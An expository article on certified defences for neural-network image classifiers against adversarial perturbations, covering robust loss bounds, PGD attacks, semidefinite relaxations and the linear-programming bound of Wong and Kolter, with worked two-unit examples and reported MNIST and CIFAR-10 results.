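# Certified defences trained on convex-relaxation losses for a chosen perturbation set

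## Worst-case loss and the upper bound that replaces it

A certified defence trains a neural network so that, for many inputs, one can prove that no small change to the input alters the network's answer. These methods were developed around image classifiers, which can fail on pictures that look ordinary to a person. Someone who knows the network can slightly change the pixels of a correctly classified photograph so that the network mislabels it, often with high confidence. The altered picture is called an adversarial example.

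Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed the label that GoogLeNet, a large image-recognition network, gave to a photograph by shifting each pixel by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. On MNIST, a standard set of small grey images of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, shifts of 0.25 made a neural network that normally made very few mistakes misread 89.4% of the test images. Training on altered images reduced that to 17.9%. Training on images with random noise of the same size barely helped (the error stayed between 86% and 91%), because random changes mostly cancel out, while an attacker's changes all push the network's output in the same direction.

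Such repairs tended not to last. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, say that two well-known defences, including one that trained on Goodfellow's attack, looked sound until someone wrote a stronger attack. Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, report that attackers broke many of the defences submitted to that year's ICLR conference before peer review ended. Both papers propose computing an upper bound on the loss that any attack within the chosen perturbation set can cause, and training the network to make that bound small.

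### The perturbation set, the margin and two replacements

A proof that a network resists all attacks must specify which attacks count. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) define a perturbation set, the set of altered inputs from which the attacker may choose. The attacker may know everything about the network but can only use inputs in this set. The usual choice is the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, which contains every input that differs from the original by at most ε in each coordinate. Raghunathan and colleagues acknowledge that the ball is only a proxy for "imperceptible".

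A classifier gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest one. For an input x with correct class y, the margin against a rival class j is the difference of their scores, m_j(x) = f_y(x) − f_j(x). The prediction holds against that rival while the margin is positive. (Raghunathan and colleagues subtract the other way round, so that a positive value means the attacker has won.)

Mądry and colleagues then write robust training as one optimisation problem inside another:

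min over θ of E[ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, E is the average over the data, S is the set of allowed changes δ, and L is a loss that grows as the prediction gets worse. The inner maximum is the robust loss. If it is small enough, the loss is small for every allowed change, so none of them causes a wrong prediction.

Practitioners make two substitutions in this expression before minimising it. The two are easy to confuse because each replaces one loss with another.

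The loss L stands in for classification error, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The gradient of this error with respect to the weights is zero almost everywhere, so it can't guide training. Practitioners therefore use the cross-entropy, log(1 + Σ_j exp(−m_j)), or the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − min_j m_j), where m_j is the correct class's score minus the score of rival class j. Both losses fall as these margins grow. If any rival scores at least as high as the correct class, the cross-entropy is at least log 2 and the hinge loss is at least 1, so a value below either threshold rules out an error.

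The second replacement concerns the inner maximum, which ranges over infinitely many inputs. Training replaces it with a surrogate loss that a computer can evaluate and differentiate. Ordinary training already makes the first replacement, which doesn't affect the proof because the check after training uses the signs of the margins, not the cross-entropy. A certified defence's guarantees depend entirely on how it makes the second replacement.

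The two meet in a simple observation. Wong and Kolter require that adding the same constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged, which is true of cross-entropy and hinge loss alike. Such a loss depends on the margins alone. So if a method can produce, for each rival j, a number b_j that m_j never falls below anywhere in the perturbation set, then

robust loss ≤ log(1 + Σ_j exp(−b_j)).

Replacing each margin in the loss with a lower bound b_j on the margin over rival class j gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Each b_j is sound if it never exceeds the true worst-case margin. If the b_j are sound and all positive, they form a certificate, a proof that no perturbation in the set changes the correct prediction for this network and input. The loss bound can be loose even when every b_j is exact, because different perturbations may minimise the margins over different rival classes,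 while the formula combines these minimum margins as if a single perturbation produced them all. This does not weaken the certificate, because the prediction stays correct across the set exactly when each worst-case margin, taken separately, is positive.

The numbers b_j come from a convex relaxation. As the input ranges over the perturbation set, the values inside the network form a non-convex set, which is hard to minimise over. The relaxation encloses this set in a larger convex one and minimises over that instead. The larger set contains everything the attacker can achieve and some things he cannot, so its minimum is a lower bound on the true minimum. Raghunathan and colleagues build the larger set by semidefinite programming for networks with one hidden layer, and Wong and Kolter use linear programming for deeper networks.

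### Attacks approach the maximum from below

An attack also gives an estimate of the robust loss, and a much cheaper one. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step: it moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats smaller steps of the same sort,

x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇_x L) ),

where α is the step size and Π moves the point back into the perturbation set whenever a step has left it. The search usually starts from a random member of the set. Training on the inputs it finds is adversarial training. Whatever the attack finds is one member of the set, so its loss is at most the maximum. Adversarial training minimises a lower bound.

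The loss found by an attack is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and how close it comes depends on the attack. For one MNIST network at ε = 0.3, Mądry and colleagues measured 95.6% accuracy under the one-step attack, 93.2% under PGD with 40 steps, and 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 restarts. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around single images and found that the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers, which is decent evidence that gradient attacks of this type would not find much higher losses. They concede that isolated maxima with a much larger loss could still exist.

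Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, compared an attack's results with the exact minimum, which limited them to a network with fewer than 100 hidden units. For each of ten digits, they looked for the smallest change that would make the network output each of the nine wrong labels. Where the exact search finished, a strong iterative attack needed changes about 12% larger than necessary on average under the ℓ∞ measure. In many instances, though, the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than what the attack had found, because gradient descent had stopped at a local minimum.

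Raghunathan and colleagues object that the lower bound is not only inaccurate but also steers training towards weights for which it is loose. Training minimises the objective, and a lower bound is small both where the network is robust and where the attack happens to fail. Gradient descent cannot distinguish the two cases. An upper bound overestimates the worst-case loss where it is loose, so minimising it steers training towards networks on which the bound is tight.

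I find this persuasive against weak attacks, and there is direct evidence for it.

When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on one-step attacks at large ε, the networks overfitted to those examples and had no resistance to PGD. Training on PGD itself did more than defeat the attacks known at the time, at least on a very small network. Carlini and colleagues computed the exact size of the smallest change that would make a network assign an image to a target class, before and after such training. On the 35 image-and-target pairs where the search finished for both networks, the average rose by a factor of 4.2.

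Training on the upper bound can also cause problems, because a bound far above the true worst-case loss penalises networks for weaknesses they do not have. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), the best certified training methods now all combine attacks with bounds. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) reports that a loss that can be adjusted between the lower and upper bounds is crucial for performance.

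### Why not compute the maximum exactly

A complete verifier is a program that, given enough time, decides for certain whether an attack on an input exists. For most networks in this field, the difficulty comes from the ReLU unit, which outputs max(z, 0). The unit is on when its input z is positive, which it passes through unchanged, and off when z is negative, which it turns into zero. The pre-activation bounds ℓ and u are lower and upper limits on z over the whole perturbation set. If both have the same sign, the unit stays on or stays off and behaves as a linear function. If ℓ is negative and u is positive, the unit is unstable, and the verifier may have to split the problem into two, one with the unit on and one with it off. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes this splitting step. With n unstable units there can be 2ⁿ cases.

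*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so nobody should expect a method that is fast on every network. Its solver avoids most of the case splits on ReLU units in practice. Even so, on an aircraft collision-avoidance network with 300 ReLU units and only five inputs, the solver took 14,560 seconds (about four hours) to prove one point safe at radius 0.1, compared with six seconds for the same point at radius 0.01.

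Verifiers improved quickly but remained far too slow for use in training. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) gave each unstable unit a variable restricted to 0 or 1. They spent most of the effort on tightening ℓ and u so that few units needed such a variable, and handled networks with over 100,000 ReLUs. Verification took 3.5 seconds per image on a robustly trained MNIST network, which is acceptable for a test set. At that rate, one pass over MNIST's 60,000 training images would take about 59 hours, and 100 passes about eight months. Wong and Kolter's 100 passes with their bound took about five hours on a single graphics processor, and the difference in hardware is too small to change the conclusion. Most networks would also take longer than 3.5 seconds per image early in training, because this network had already been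 trained in a way that made it easy to verify. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) still treats the exact worst-case loss as computationally out of reach for training.

### The linear classifier

There is one case where no approximation is necessary. Let the scores be linear in the input, and let w be the weight vector of the correct class minus that of the rival. A change δ then shifts the margin by w·δ. In the ℓ∞ ball each coordinate of δ can move freely between −ε and ε, so the attacker does best by setting δ_i = −ε · sign(w_i), which lowers the margin by ε|w_i| in every coordinate. Adding these up gives

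worst margin = m(x) − ε‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. For another norm ball the same formula holds with the dual norm of w, which measures the largest change that a linear function can undergo over a ball of radius 1. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1. The dual of ℓ2, ordinary Euclidean length, is ℓ2 itself, and there the attacker moves straight against w.

The formula explains why tiny changes do so much damage. If the average absolute weight is a and the image has n pixels, the margin drops by εan, which grows with the number of pixels even though each pixel still changes by at most ε. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model (logistic regression) to tell threes from sevens. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% on images perturbed with ε = 0.25.

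With two classes, labels y = ±1 and score w·x + b, the robust loss is therefore log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))), which one can minimise like any other loss. This resembles adding a penalty on ‖w‖₁ to the training objective, but the ‖w‖₁ term is inside the logarithm, so its effect shrinks once the margin is large enough, while that of an ordinary weight penalty does not. The difference mattered when Goodfellow and colleagues moved to neural networks on MNIST. Adversarial training worked well at ε = 0.25, but an ℓ1 penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left the network stuck at over 5% error on its training data. They attributed this to the penalty overestimating what an attacker can do.

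### A network with two hidden units

Hidden units break the formula, and a network small enough to solve by hand is enough to see how. Take the input (x₁, x₂) = (0.5, 0.25) and the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5, so that x₁ runs from 0 to 1 and x₂ from −0.25 to 0.75. There are two hidden units and a single rival class, with margin

m = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 1.

At the clean input the units output 0.75 and 0.25, and the margin is 1.5.

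The input to each hidden unit is linear, so the dual-norm formula gives its exact range. Each has weights of absolute value 1 and 1, hence ‖w‖₁ = 2, and can move by 0.5 × 2 = 1 in either direction. The pre-activation bounds are therefore −0.25 and 1.75 for the first unit and −0.75 and 1.25 for the second. Both units are unstable. That leaves four cases, and within each of them the margin is linear:

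| First unit | Second unit | Margin | Smallest value in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 1 + 2x₂ | 0.5 |
| on | off | 1 + x₁ + x₂ | 1 |
| off | on | 1 − x₁ + x₂ | 0.5 |
| off | off | 1 | 1 |

The exact worst margin is 0.5. The attacker reaches it by leaving x₁ alone and lowering x₂ to −0.25, where the units output 0.25 and 0.75. Since the worst margin is positive, the prediction is safe, and the table is a complete verification of this small example. A sound method might prove only a looser lower bound on the margin. A bound of 0.2 would still certify the input, but a bound of −0.1 would not, even though the input is safe.

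The gradient of the margin at the clean input is (0, 2), so an attack that takes one signed step of size 0.5 from there reaches the worst point. From other starting points, an attack can fail. If PGD starts at (0.25, 0.5) with steps of 0.25, it moves to (0, 0.25) and then to (0, 0), where the input to both ReLU units is exactly zero. Standard software takes the slope of a ReLU at zero to be zero, so the gradient vanishes and the search stops at a margin of 1. The cross-entropy at that point is 0.31, while the true robust loss is 0.47. This starting point is contrived, but nothing in the attack's output would show that it had missed the worst point.

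### Certified error and attack error

For a whole test set, two error rates bracket the one that matters. The attack error is the share of test inputs that the network misclassifies under a particular attack. The certified error is the share that the network misclassifies or for which the method finds no certificate; Wong and Kolter call it the robust error, and certified accuracy is one minus it. The true worst-case error is the share of inputs for which some member of the perturbation set gets a wrong answer. Every successful attack exhibits such a member, so the attack error cannot exceed the true rate. Every certificate rules such a member out, so the true rate cannot exceed the certified error:

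attack error ≤ true worst-case error ≤ certified error.

For an MNIST network trained on Wong and Kolter's bound, Tjeng and colleagues determined for every test image whether any perturbation within ε = 0.1 could cause an error, and found a true worst-case error of 4.38%. Wong and Kolter reported 4.11% error under PGD and a certified bound of 5.82% for a network of the same architecture. The weights may not be identical, so the comparison is approximate, but it suggests that PGD underestimated the worst-case error by roughly a quarter of a percentage point and that the bound overestimated it by about one and a half points.

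The gap between PGD error and certified error is this narrow only because the network was trained on the bound. For a conventionally trained network of the same design, Wong and Kolter report 81.68% error under PGD and a certified error of 100%. The bound could not certify any of the test images, though up to 18% of them might be safe.

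## The semidefinite bound for networks with one hidden layer

For a linear classifier, the worst margin is the clean margin minus ε times the ℓ1 norm of the weight vector, and that weight vector is the gradient of the margin with respect to the input. In a network with one hidden layer, the gradient varies with the input, so Raghunathan and colleagues extend the formula by bounding the gradient's ℓ1 norm over all inputs. Their bound subtracts an amount that depends only on the weights, so one computation per pair of classes covers every input, whereas Wong and Kolter's bound requires a new computation for each image.

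### The gradient along the path

The network has d input coordinates and h hidden units. W is the matrix of its first-layer weights, V is the matrix of its second-layer weights, and σ is the activation function, for example ReLU. The margin over one rival class is m(x) = vᵀσ(Wx), where v is the row of V for the correct class minus the row for the rival.

The fast gradient sign method relies on the gradient at x to estimate the worst margin as m(x) − ε‖∇m(x)‖₁. This estimate is accurate only very close to x. Several early defences made the gradient small at the training points. Raghunathan and colleagues point out that the resulting networks curve sharply right next to those points, so the estimate is unreliable there and other attacks still succeed.

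An exact expression needs the gradient along the whole way. Walk in a straight line from x to the altered input x̃ and add up the changes:

m(x̃) = m(x) + ∫₀¹ ∇m(x + τ(x̃ − x)) · (x̃ − x) dτ.

The ball is convex, so every point on the line lies inside it. At each of those points the dual-norm argument for linear functions applies, and the integrand is at least −ε times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient there. Therefore

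m(x̃) ≥ m(x) − ε · max ‖∇m(x′)‖₁, with the maximum over all x′ in the ball.

ReLU has no derivative at zero, but the argument only needs derivatives almost everywhere.

### Activation derivatives set free

By the chain rule, ∇m(x′) = A σ′(Wx′), where A = Wᵀ diag(v). The entry Aᵢₖ is the effect of pixel i on the margin through hidden unit k when that unit is on. The gradient depends on x′ only through the activation derivatives σ′(Wx′), which for ReLU are 1 for units that are on and 0 for units that are off.

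Finding which combinations of on and off actually occur in the ball is the hard part of the problem, and Raghunathan and colleagues skip it. They allow the vector of derivatives, s, to take any values between 0 and 1, whether or not some input produces them:

max ‖∇m(x′)‖₁ ≤ G_QP = max over s ∈ [0,1]ʰ of ‖As‖₁ = max over s ∈ [0,1]ʰ and t ∈ [−1,1]ᵈ of tᵀAs.

The last expression is largest when each entry of t is +1 or −1, matching the sign of the corresponding entry of As, so the product becomes a sum of absolute values. For the sigmoid, a smooth activation function whose derivative never exceeds 1/4, the bound is a quarter as large.

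This step removes the input from the problem, which can make the bound much looser. Consider the single-input function m(x) = ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(−x − 1). One unit is on only above 1 and the other only below −1, so the slope is never more than 1. If the derivatives are free, both units can be on together, and the bound on the slope is 2. *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness* (Wang, Prakriya and Jha, 2022) describes G_QP as the "formal" global Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast the function can change anywhere. They note that a true Lipschitz constant would have to account for the hidden units' bias terms, which decide where each unit switches on.

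### The likeness to MAXCUT and the semidefinite relaxation

The objective tᵀAs multiplies unknowns by unknowns, so maximising it is a non-convex quadratic program. Raghunathan and colleagues compare it to MAXCUT, the NP-hard problem of splitting a graph's nodes into two groups to maximise the total weight of the edges between them. MAXCUT also maximises a quadratic expression over variables between −1 and 1. Wang and colleagues proved that computing G_QP is MAXSNP-hard, so no fast algorithm can come arbitrarily close to the answer unless P = NP.

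For MAXCUT, Goemans and Williamson showed in 1995 that a semidefinite program gives a good approximation. The same recipe works here. First put all the unknowns on the same scale by replacing s with (1 + s)/2, so that the new s runs from −1 to 1:

G_QP = max ½ tᵀA(**1** + s),

where **1** is the vector of ones. Then stack the constant 1, t and s into one vector y of length D = d + h + 1, and arrange the coefficients in a symmetric matrix M with these blocks:

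| | 1 | t | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | (A**1**)ᵀ | 0 |
| **t** | A**1** | 0 | A |
| **s** | 0 | Aᵀ | 0 |

Multiplying out gives yᵀMy = 2tᵀA**1** + 2tᵀAs, so G_QP is the maximum of ¼yᵀMy. (The matrix printed in the original paper appears to pair the constant with s instead of t, which does not reproduce the paper's own quadratic program. Wang and colleagues pair it with t, as here, and call the two semidefinite programs essentially the same.)

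The product yᵀMy equals ⟨M, yyᵀ⟩, the sum of the entrywise products of M and the matrix yyᵀ. That matrix has diagonal entries of at most 1, has rank one, and is positive semidefinite, meaning that its entries are the inner products of some list of vectors. Only the rank condition makes the problem non-convex. Dropping it leaves

G_SDP = ¼ · max ⟨M, P⟩ over all positive semidefinite P with diagonal entries of at most 1.

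This is a semidefinite program, a convex problem that standard software solves to any desired accuracy. The relaxation replaces each number between −1 and 1 with a vector of length at most 1, and each product of two numbers with an inner product. Two vectors can stand at any angle to each other, rather than only agreeing or disagreeing in sign as numbers do, so the relaxation can reach values that the original problem cannot.

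Wang and colleagues show that G_SDP is at most G_QP multiplied by Grothendieck's constant, whose exact value is unknown but below 1.783. The original paper had treated the relaxation as a heuristic. The guarantee covers only the last step, from G_QP to G_SDP. The loss from treating the activation derivatives as free variables has no such limit, because a network can have many units that are never active together.

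### The worked example

The network with two hidden units from the previous section has margin ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 1, clean margin 1.5 and, at ε = 0.5, an exact worst margin of 0.5. When the ReLUs have derivatives s₁ and s₂, the margin's gradient is (s₁ − s₂, s₁ + s₂), which has ℓ1 norm 2·max(s₁, s₂). The largest value of this norm is 2, so the quadratic program gives a margin of 1.5 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5, which is exact in this case.

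In the relaxation, s₁ and s₂ become unit vectors. Let 2φ be the angle between them. When the remaining vectors are chosen to maximize the objective, it equals 1 + cos φ + sin φ. If s₁ and s₂ were numbers, φ could only be 0 (same sign) or 90° (opposite signs), and the objective would be 2 in both cases. As vectors, they can also be at right angles (φ = 45°), which raises the objective to its maximum of 1 + √2 ≈ 2.414. The certified margin is then 1.5 − 0.5 × 2.414 ≈ 0.293, which is positive, so the input is still certified.

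Raghunathan and colleagues compare their bound with two simpler ones that others had used to measure or reduce vulnerability. The spectral bound multiplies together the most that each layer can stretch a vector's Euclidean length. It subtracts ε√d · ‖W‖₂ · ‖v‖₂ from the margin, where ‖W‖₂ is the largest singular value of W. The factor √d appears because the corners of an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε are at Euclidean distance ε√d from its centre. The Frobenius bound replaces ‖W‖₂ with the square root of the sum of the squared weights in W. This value is never smaller than ‖W‖₂, and ordinary weight decay already keeps it down. The bounds for the example are as follows.

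| Method | Amount subtracted per unit of ε | Certified margin at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic program | 2 | 0.5 |
| Semidefinite relaxation | 2.414 | 0.293 |
| Spectral bound | 2.828 | 0.086 |
| Frobenius bound | 4 | −0.5 |

### One penalty for every input

G_SDP does not depend on x or ε, so it needs to be computed only once for each pair of classes. A network with ten classes has 45 pairs and therefore requires 45 semidefinite programs. The order within a pair doesn't matter, because exchanging the two classes flips the sign of v, which t can undo. Once these are solved, certifying an image takes one evaluation of the network and nine subtractions, m_j(x) − ε·G_j, where G_j is the value of G_SDP for the correct class and rival j.

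The subtracted amount grows linearly in ε, so each image's certified radius is the smallest of the ratios m_j(x)/G_j. In the example, this radius is 1.5/2.414 ≈ 0.62, although the network actually withstands every attack of size up to 0.75.

The price is that an image in a flat region of the network's landscape loses just as much margin as one beside a cliff.

### Why any dual value is a certificate

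Training needs the bound at every step, and solving a semidefinite program each time would be far too slow. Duality gets around this. Take any vector c of D non-negative numbers. For every allowed P,

⟨M, P⟩ = ⟨M − diag(c), P⟩ + Σ cᵢPᵢᵢ ≤ D · λ⁺(M − diag(c)) + Σ cᵢ,

where λ⁺ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix, or zero if all eigenvalues are negative. The inner product of a symmetric matrix with a positive semidefinite P is at most λ⁺ times the sum of P's diagonal, and that sum is at most D because no diagonal entry exceeds 1. The same limit on the diagonal accounts for the term Σ cᵢ.

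The inequality holds for every c, so a quarter of the right-hand side is always a sound value to subtract per unit of ε, even if the optimiser stops early or never comes near the best c. Minimising the right-hand side over c gives the exact maximum of ⟨M, P⟩.

In the example, D is 5. With c = 0, the largest eigenvalue is √6, the right-hand side is about 12.25, and the certified margin is −0.03, which is valid but useless. With c = (2, 1.5, 3.5, 1.5, 1.5), in the order 1, t₁, t₂, s₁, s₂, the matrix M − diag(c) has no positive eigenvalue, so the right-hand side is the sum of the entries of c, 10, and the certified margin is 1.5 − 0.5 × 2.5 = 0.25. The best c raises the margin only to 0.293.

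### From certificate to regulariser

Raghunathan and colleagues minimise the dual expression together with the ordinary loss, over the weights and the vectors c at once:

Σ_n loss(x_n, y_n) + Σ_pairs β_ij · [ D · λ⁺(M_ij − diag(c_ij)) + Σ_k max(c_ij,k, 0) ].

Here M_ij is the matrix M for classes i and j, c_ij is the dual vector for that pair, and β_ij sets the strength of the penalty. The sum uses max(c, 0) so that the bound stays valid when gradient descent makes an entry of c negative. Most of the computation in a gradient step goes into finding the top eigenvector of each matrix, which the Lanczos algorithm, an iterative method, does quickly. For MNIST with 500 hidden units, the matrices have 784 + 500 + 1 = 1,285 rows. To save time, each step updates only the nine pairs that contain one randomly chosen class.

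This objective adds the penalty outside the loss instead of replacing the margins inside the loss with lower bounds. For the hinge loss, lowering every margin by at most some amount raises the loss by at most that amount, so the total is an upper bound on the average robust loss if every β_ij is at least ε/4 and the loss is an average over the training set. With smaller coefficients, the penalty is only a regulariser. The certificate is sound either way because it depends on the weights and c, not the value of the objective.

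The objective encodes the shape of the perturbation set through t, whose coordinates each range from −1 to 1 for the ℓ∞ ball. The radius ε doesn't appear in the objective and affects training only through the strength of the penalty. Raghunathan and colleagues chose that strength, and every other setting, based on the error under PGD at ε = 0.1. Using the same coefficient of 0.05 for every pair of classes gave reasonably good bounds, but some pairs limited the certificate much more often than others. Weighting each pair by how often it did so improved both the certified error and the error under attack.

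### The MNIST result

The experiments used networks with 500 hidden units on MNIST; larger hidden layers did not help much. At ε = 0.1, the network trained on the semidefinite penalty had 4.2% error on clean images and a certified error of 35%. Its error under PGD is 15% in the paper's table of results and 16% in the text. The paper established that a network could be trained to be certifiable, but its figures are now of historical interest. Even in the same year, Wong and Kolter's convolutional network had a certified error of 5.82% at the same ε.

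Four comparison networks of the same size support that claim. Raghunathan and colleagues trained one normally, one with a penalty on the Frobenius norm, one with a penalty on the spectral norm, and one on PGD examples. The semidefinite bound was tighter than the spectral and Frobenius bounds on all four, but still too loose to be of much use. The Frobenius-trained network had a fairly tight bound but little robustness. The PGD-trained network had only 11% error under PGD, but its certified upper bound on error was far higher. Both norm-penalised networks had PGD error above 35%, the semidefinite network's guaranteed maximum error under any attack.

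Networks not trained on the penalty have no dual vectors from training, so the semidefinite programs must be solved from scratch. Each program took roughly 10 minutes, and all pairs took about 8 hours. For the network trained on the penalty, the dual vectors from training gave nearly the same certified error as solving the programs fully. Raghunathan and colleagues also tested the linear bound of Wong and Kolter, and found that each bound was nearly useless on the network trained for the other.

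The certified error is about 20 percentage points higher than the PGD error, and the experiment alone doesn't show how much of that gap is real vulnerability. Under PGD, Raghunathan and colleagues' network had an error of 16%, against 11% for the PGD-trained network of the same size. From this comparison they argued that their network did worse than Mądry and colleagues' much larger one mostly because it had a single hidden layer, not because the bound was conservative. The comparison concerns robustness to an attack and leaves open how loose the certificate is, a question that a tighter relaxation soon settled.

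### The 2018 relaxation for deep networks

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, relaxed the ReLU itself instead of bounding the gradient. They used this relaxation only to check networks that were already trained, as do the later semidefinite methods described below. Of these relaxations, only the gradient bound has served as a training objective.

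The starting point is that z = ReLU(a) holds exactly when

z ≥ 0, z ≥ a and z(z − a) = 0.

The product forces z to be either 0 or a, and the two inequalities make it the larger one. An input range ℓ ≤ x ≤ u likewise becomes the quadratic condition x² ≤ (ℓ + u)x − ℓu. The inputs and hidden values form one vector with a leading 1, and P is the matrix of all pairwise products of its entries. Every condition is linear in the entries of P. The exact problem again requires P to have rank one, and the relaxation again drops that requirement but keeps P positive semidefinite. Further layers add more conditions of the same kind.

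The constraints now include the actual input, so the bound is specific to the region around it. The semidefinite relaxation also constrains the hidden units jointly, since it has to find vectors that satisfy the constraints for all of them at once, whereas a linear relaxation lets each unit take its worst value independently. The linear relaxation is tighter for a single ReLU, but Raghunathan and colleagues proved that for networks with random weights of ±1, the gap between the two bounds grows with the size of the network. With d inputs and h hidden units, the linear bound on the output is at least hd/2, while the semidefinite bound is at most a constant times h√d + d√h. On the two-unit example above, the semidefinite relaxation certifies a margin of about 0.40, between the gradient bound's 0.293 and the exact 0.5.

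On 1,000 MNIST test images at ε = 0.1, the new relaxation reduced the certified error of the old gradient-trained network from 35% to 20%. PGD error on the same images was 15%, so about three quarters of the gap between the old certified error and the PGD error came from looseness in the old bound. The network was considerably more robust than the bound used to train it could certify. Raghunathan and colleagues attribute the looseness to the fact that the old bound limits the gradient over the entire input space, while a network may have small gradients only near real data.

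The relaxation also works on networks that were not trained for any certificate. A four-layer network trained on PGD examples had 9% error under PGD and a certified error of 18%. The images without a certificate tended to be closer to misclassification, with an average margin of 1.2 under PGD, compared with 4.5 for the certified images. This result required adding bounds on the hidden values, computed by simple interval arithmetic, to the constraints on each layer. Without these bounds, the certified error rose above 90%.

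Computing the bound requires solving a separate semidefinite program for each input and rival class, and each program takes about 25 minutes on average on a four-core processor. Even with a single program per image, one pass over the 60,000 MNIST training images would take nearly three years on that machine, which is enough to explain why nobody trained on the bound.

### When the relaxation is exact

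Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, examined when the 2018 relaxation is exact. In the vector formulation, this happens when all the vectors in the solution lie along one line, because they can then be treated as ordinary numbers.

Zhang's theorem concerns a modified attack problem, in which the attacker looks for the nearest input whose output from the last hidden layer falls within a distance ρ of a chosen target, rather than the nearest input that the network assigns to a rival class. For one hidden layer, the relaxation of this problem is exact when ρ is small enough, under conditions on the weights and the target, and also when ρ is so large that the original input already qualifies. For values of ρ in between, it can be loose. For several hidden layers, it is usually loose unless the original input already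 qualifies.

Adding a second layer can make the relaxation inexact even when it leaves the network's function unchanged. Applying ReLU twice to a number gives the same result as applying it once, but in the relaxation, the second application replaces a ball-shaped constraint with a hyperbolic one, and the true answer is generally no longer the optimum. In Zhang's experiments with a convolutional MNIST network, the relaxation was exact in every instance for the first layer alone and in none with a second layer added.

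The positive half of this result has limited scope. The ordinary certification problem corresponds to letting ρ grow without limit, and in that case Zhang found the relaxation generally loose even for a network with one hidden layer, though sometimes close. The two-unit example, which gave 0.40 against a true value of 0.5, also has one hidden layer.

### Doubly non-negative matrices

Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)²*, tighten the relaxation by adding a condition that the 2018 version left out. The input a of each ReLU is the difference between a positive part, z, and a negative part, z − a. Both parts are at least zero, and their product is zero. In the exact problem, the matrix of products of all such parts therefore has no negative entries. A positive semidefinite matrix can have negative entries, because its entries are inner products of vectors that may point away from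 each other. A positive semidefinite matrix with no negative entries is called doubly non-negative.

The resulting relaxation is never looser than the 2018 one. In tests on small random networks with two inputs and varying width and depth, it matched the exact answer in all but two instances. The obstacle is again the amount of computation. Standard solvers need time that grows with the cube of the matrix size, and the direct version ran out of memory on a toy network with 11 units per layer.

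Zhang and colleagues therefore write the large matrix as YYᵀ, where Y has just two columns, and optimise over Y. This is much faster, but the new problem is non-convex, so the solver may stop at a local minimum above the relaxation's true minimum and overstate the margin. To guarantee a sound bound, a separate procedure has to prove that the solution is globally optimal. On the main test network, the fast method reached and proved the optimum in 95% of cases. However, in the present implementation the proof requires solving a semidefinite program as large as the original. None of the test networks had been trained on data, so it is still unknown whether the relaxation stays nearly exact on real networks.

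### Making semidefinite checks affordable

Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026), in *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, reduce the computation by replacing the separate programs for each rival class with a single one. They add a variable for each rival, equal to 1 for the rival that comes closest to winning and 0 for the others, and relax these variables along with the rest. One non-negative answer then certifies the image against all classes, which matters most for datasets with hundreds of classes. They also remove neurons that cannot switch between active and inactive within the perturbation set, since those need no relaxation.

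*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that semidefinite verifiers are usually limited to about 10,000 neurons, even with the best solvers and hardware acceleration. Its method starts from linear bound propagation, which encloses each activation function between straight lines and passes the resulting bounds through the layers, and uses semidefinite duality to tighten the constant term of those bounds without solving a large semidefinite program. This adds one parameter per layer, whereas a full semidefinite relaxation needs n² parameters for a layer of n neurons.

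The gain from the semidefinite correction is for ℓ2 balls. Standard bound propagation first encloses the n-dimensional ball in a box whose corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, so it also covers changes the attacker can't make. Chiu and colleagues tested a network with 65,000 neurons on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Standard bound propagation certified 2.5% of the images. Multiplying the layers' stretch factors, as in the spectral bound, certified 47.5% in almost no time, and the semidefinite correction certified 63.5% at 73 seconds per image.

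## The linear-programming bound for deep ReLU networks

The gradient bound of Raghunathan and colleagues covers a single hidden layer, and their relaxation for deeper networks is far too slow to train on. Wong and Kolter found a bound that is faster to compute and works at any depth. They enclose each ReLU between straight lines, which turns the search for the worst margin into a linear program, and then bound its optimal value without solving it.

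### Reachable outputs and the triangle

Write z₁ for the input and let each layer compute

a_(i+1) = W_i z_i + b_i, followed by z_(i+1) = max(a_(i+1), 0) in the hidden layers,

so that a holds the pre-activations of a layer and z its outputs. The last layer has no ReLU, and its pre-activations a_k are the class scores. As the input ranges over the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, the scores trace out the set of reachable outputs, which Wong and Kolter call the adversarial polytope. Each ReLU that switches on or off inside the ball puts a fold in the set, so it is not convex.

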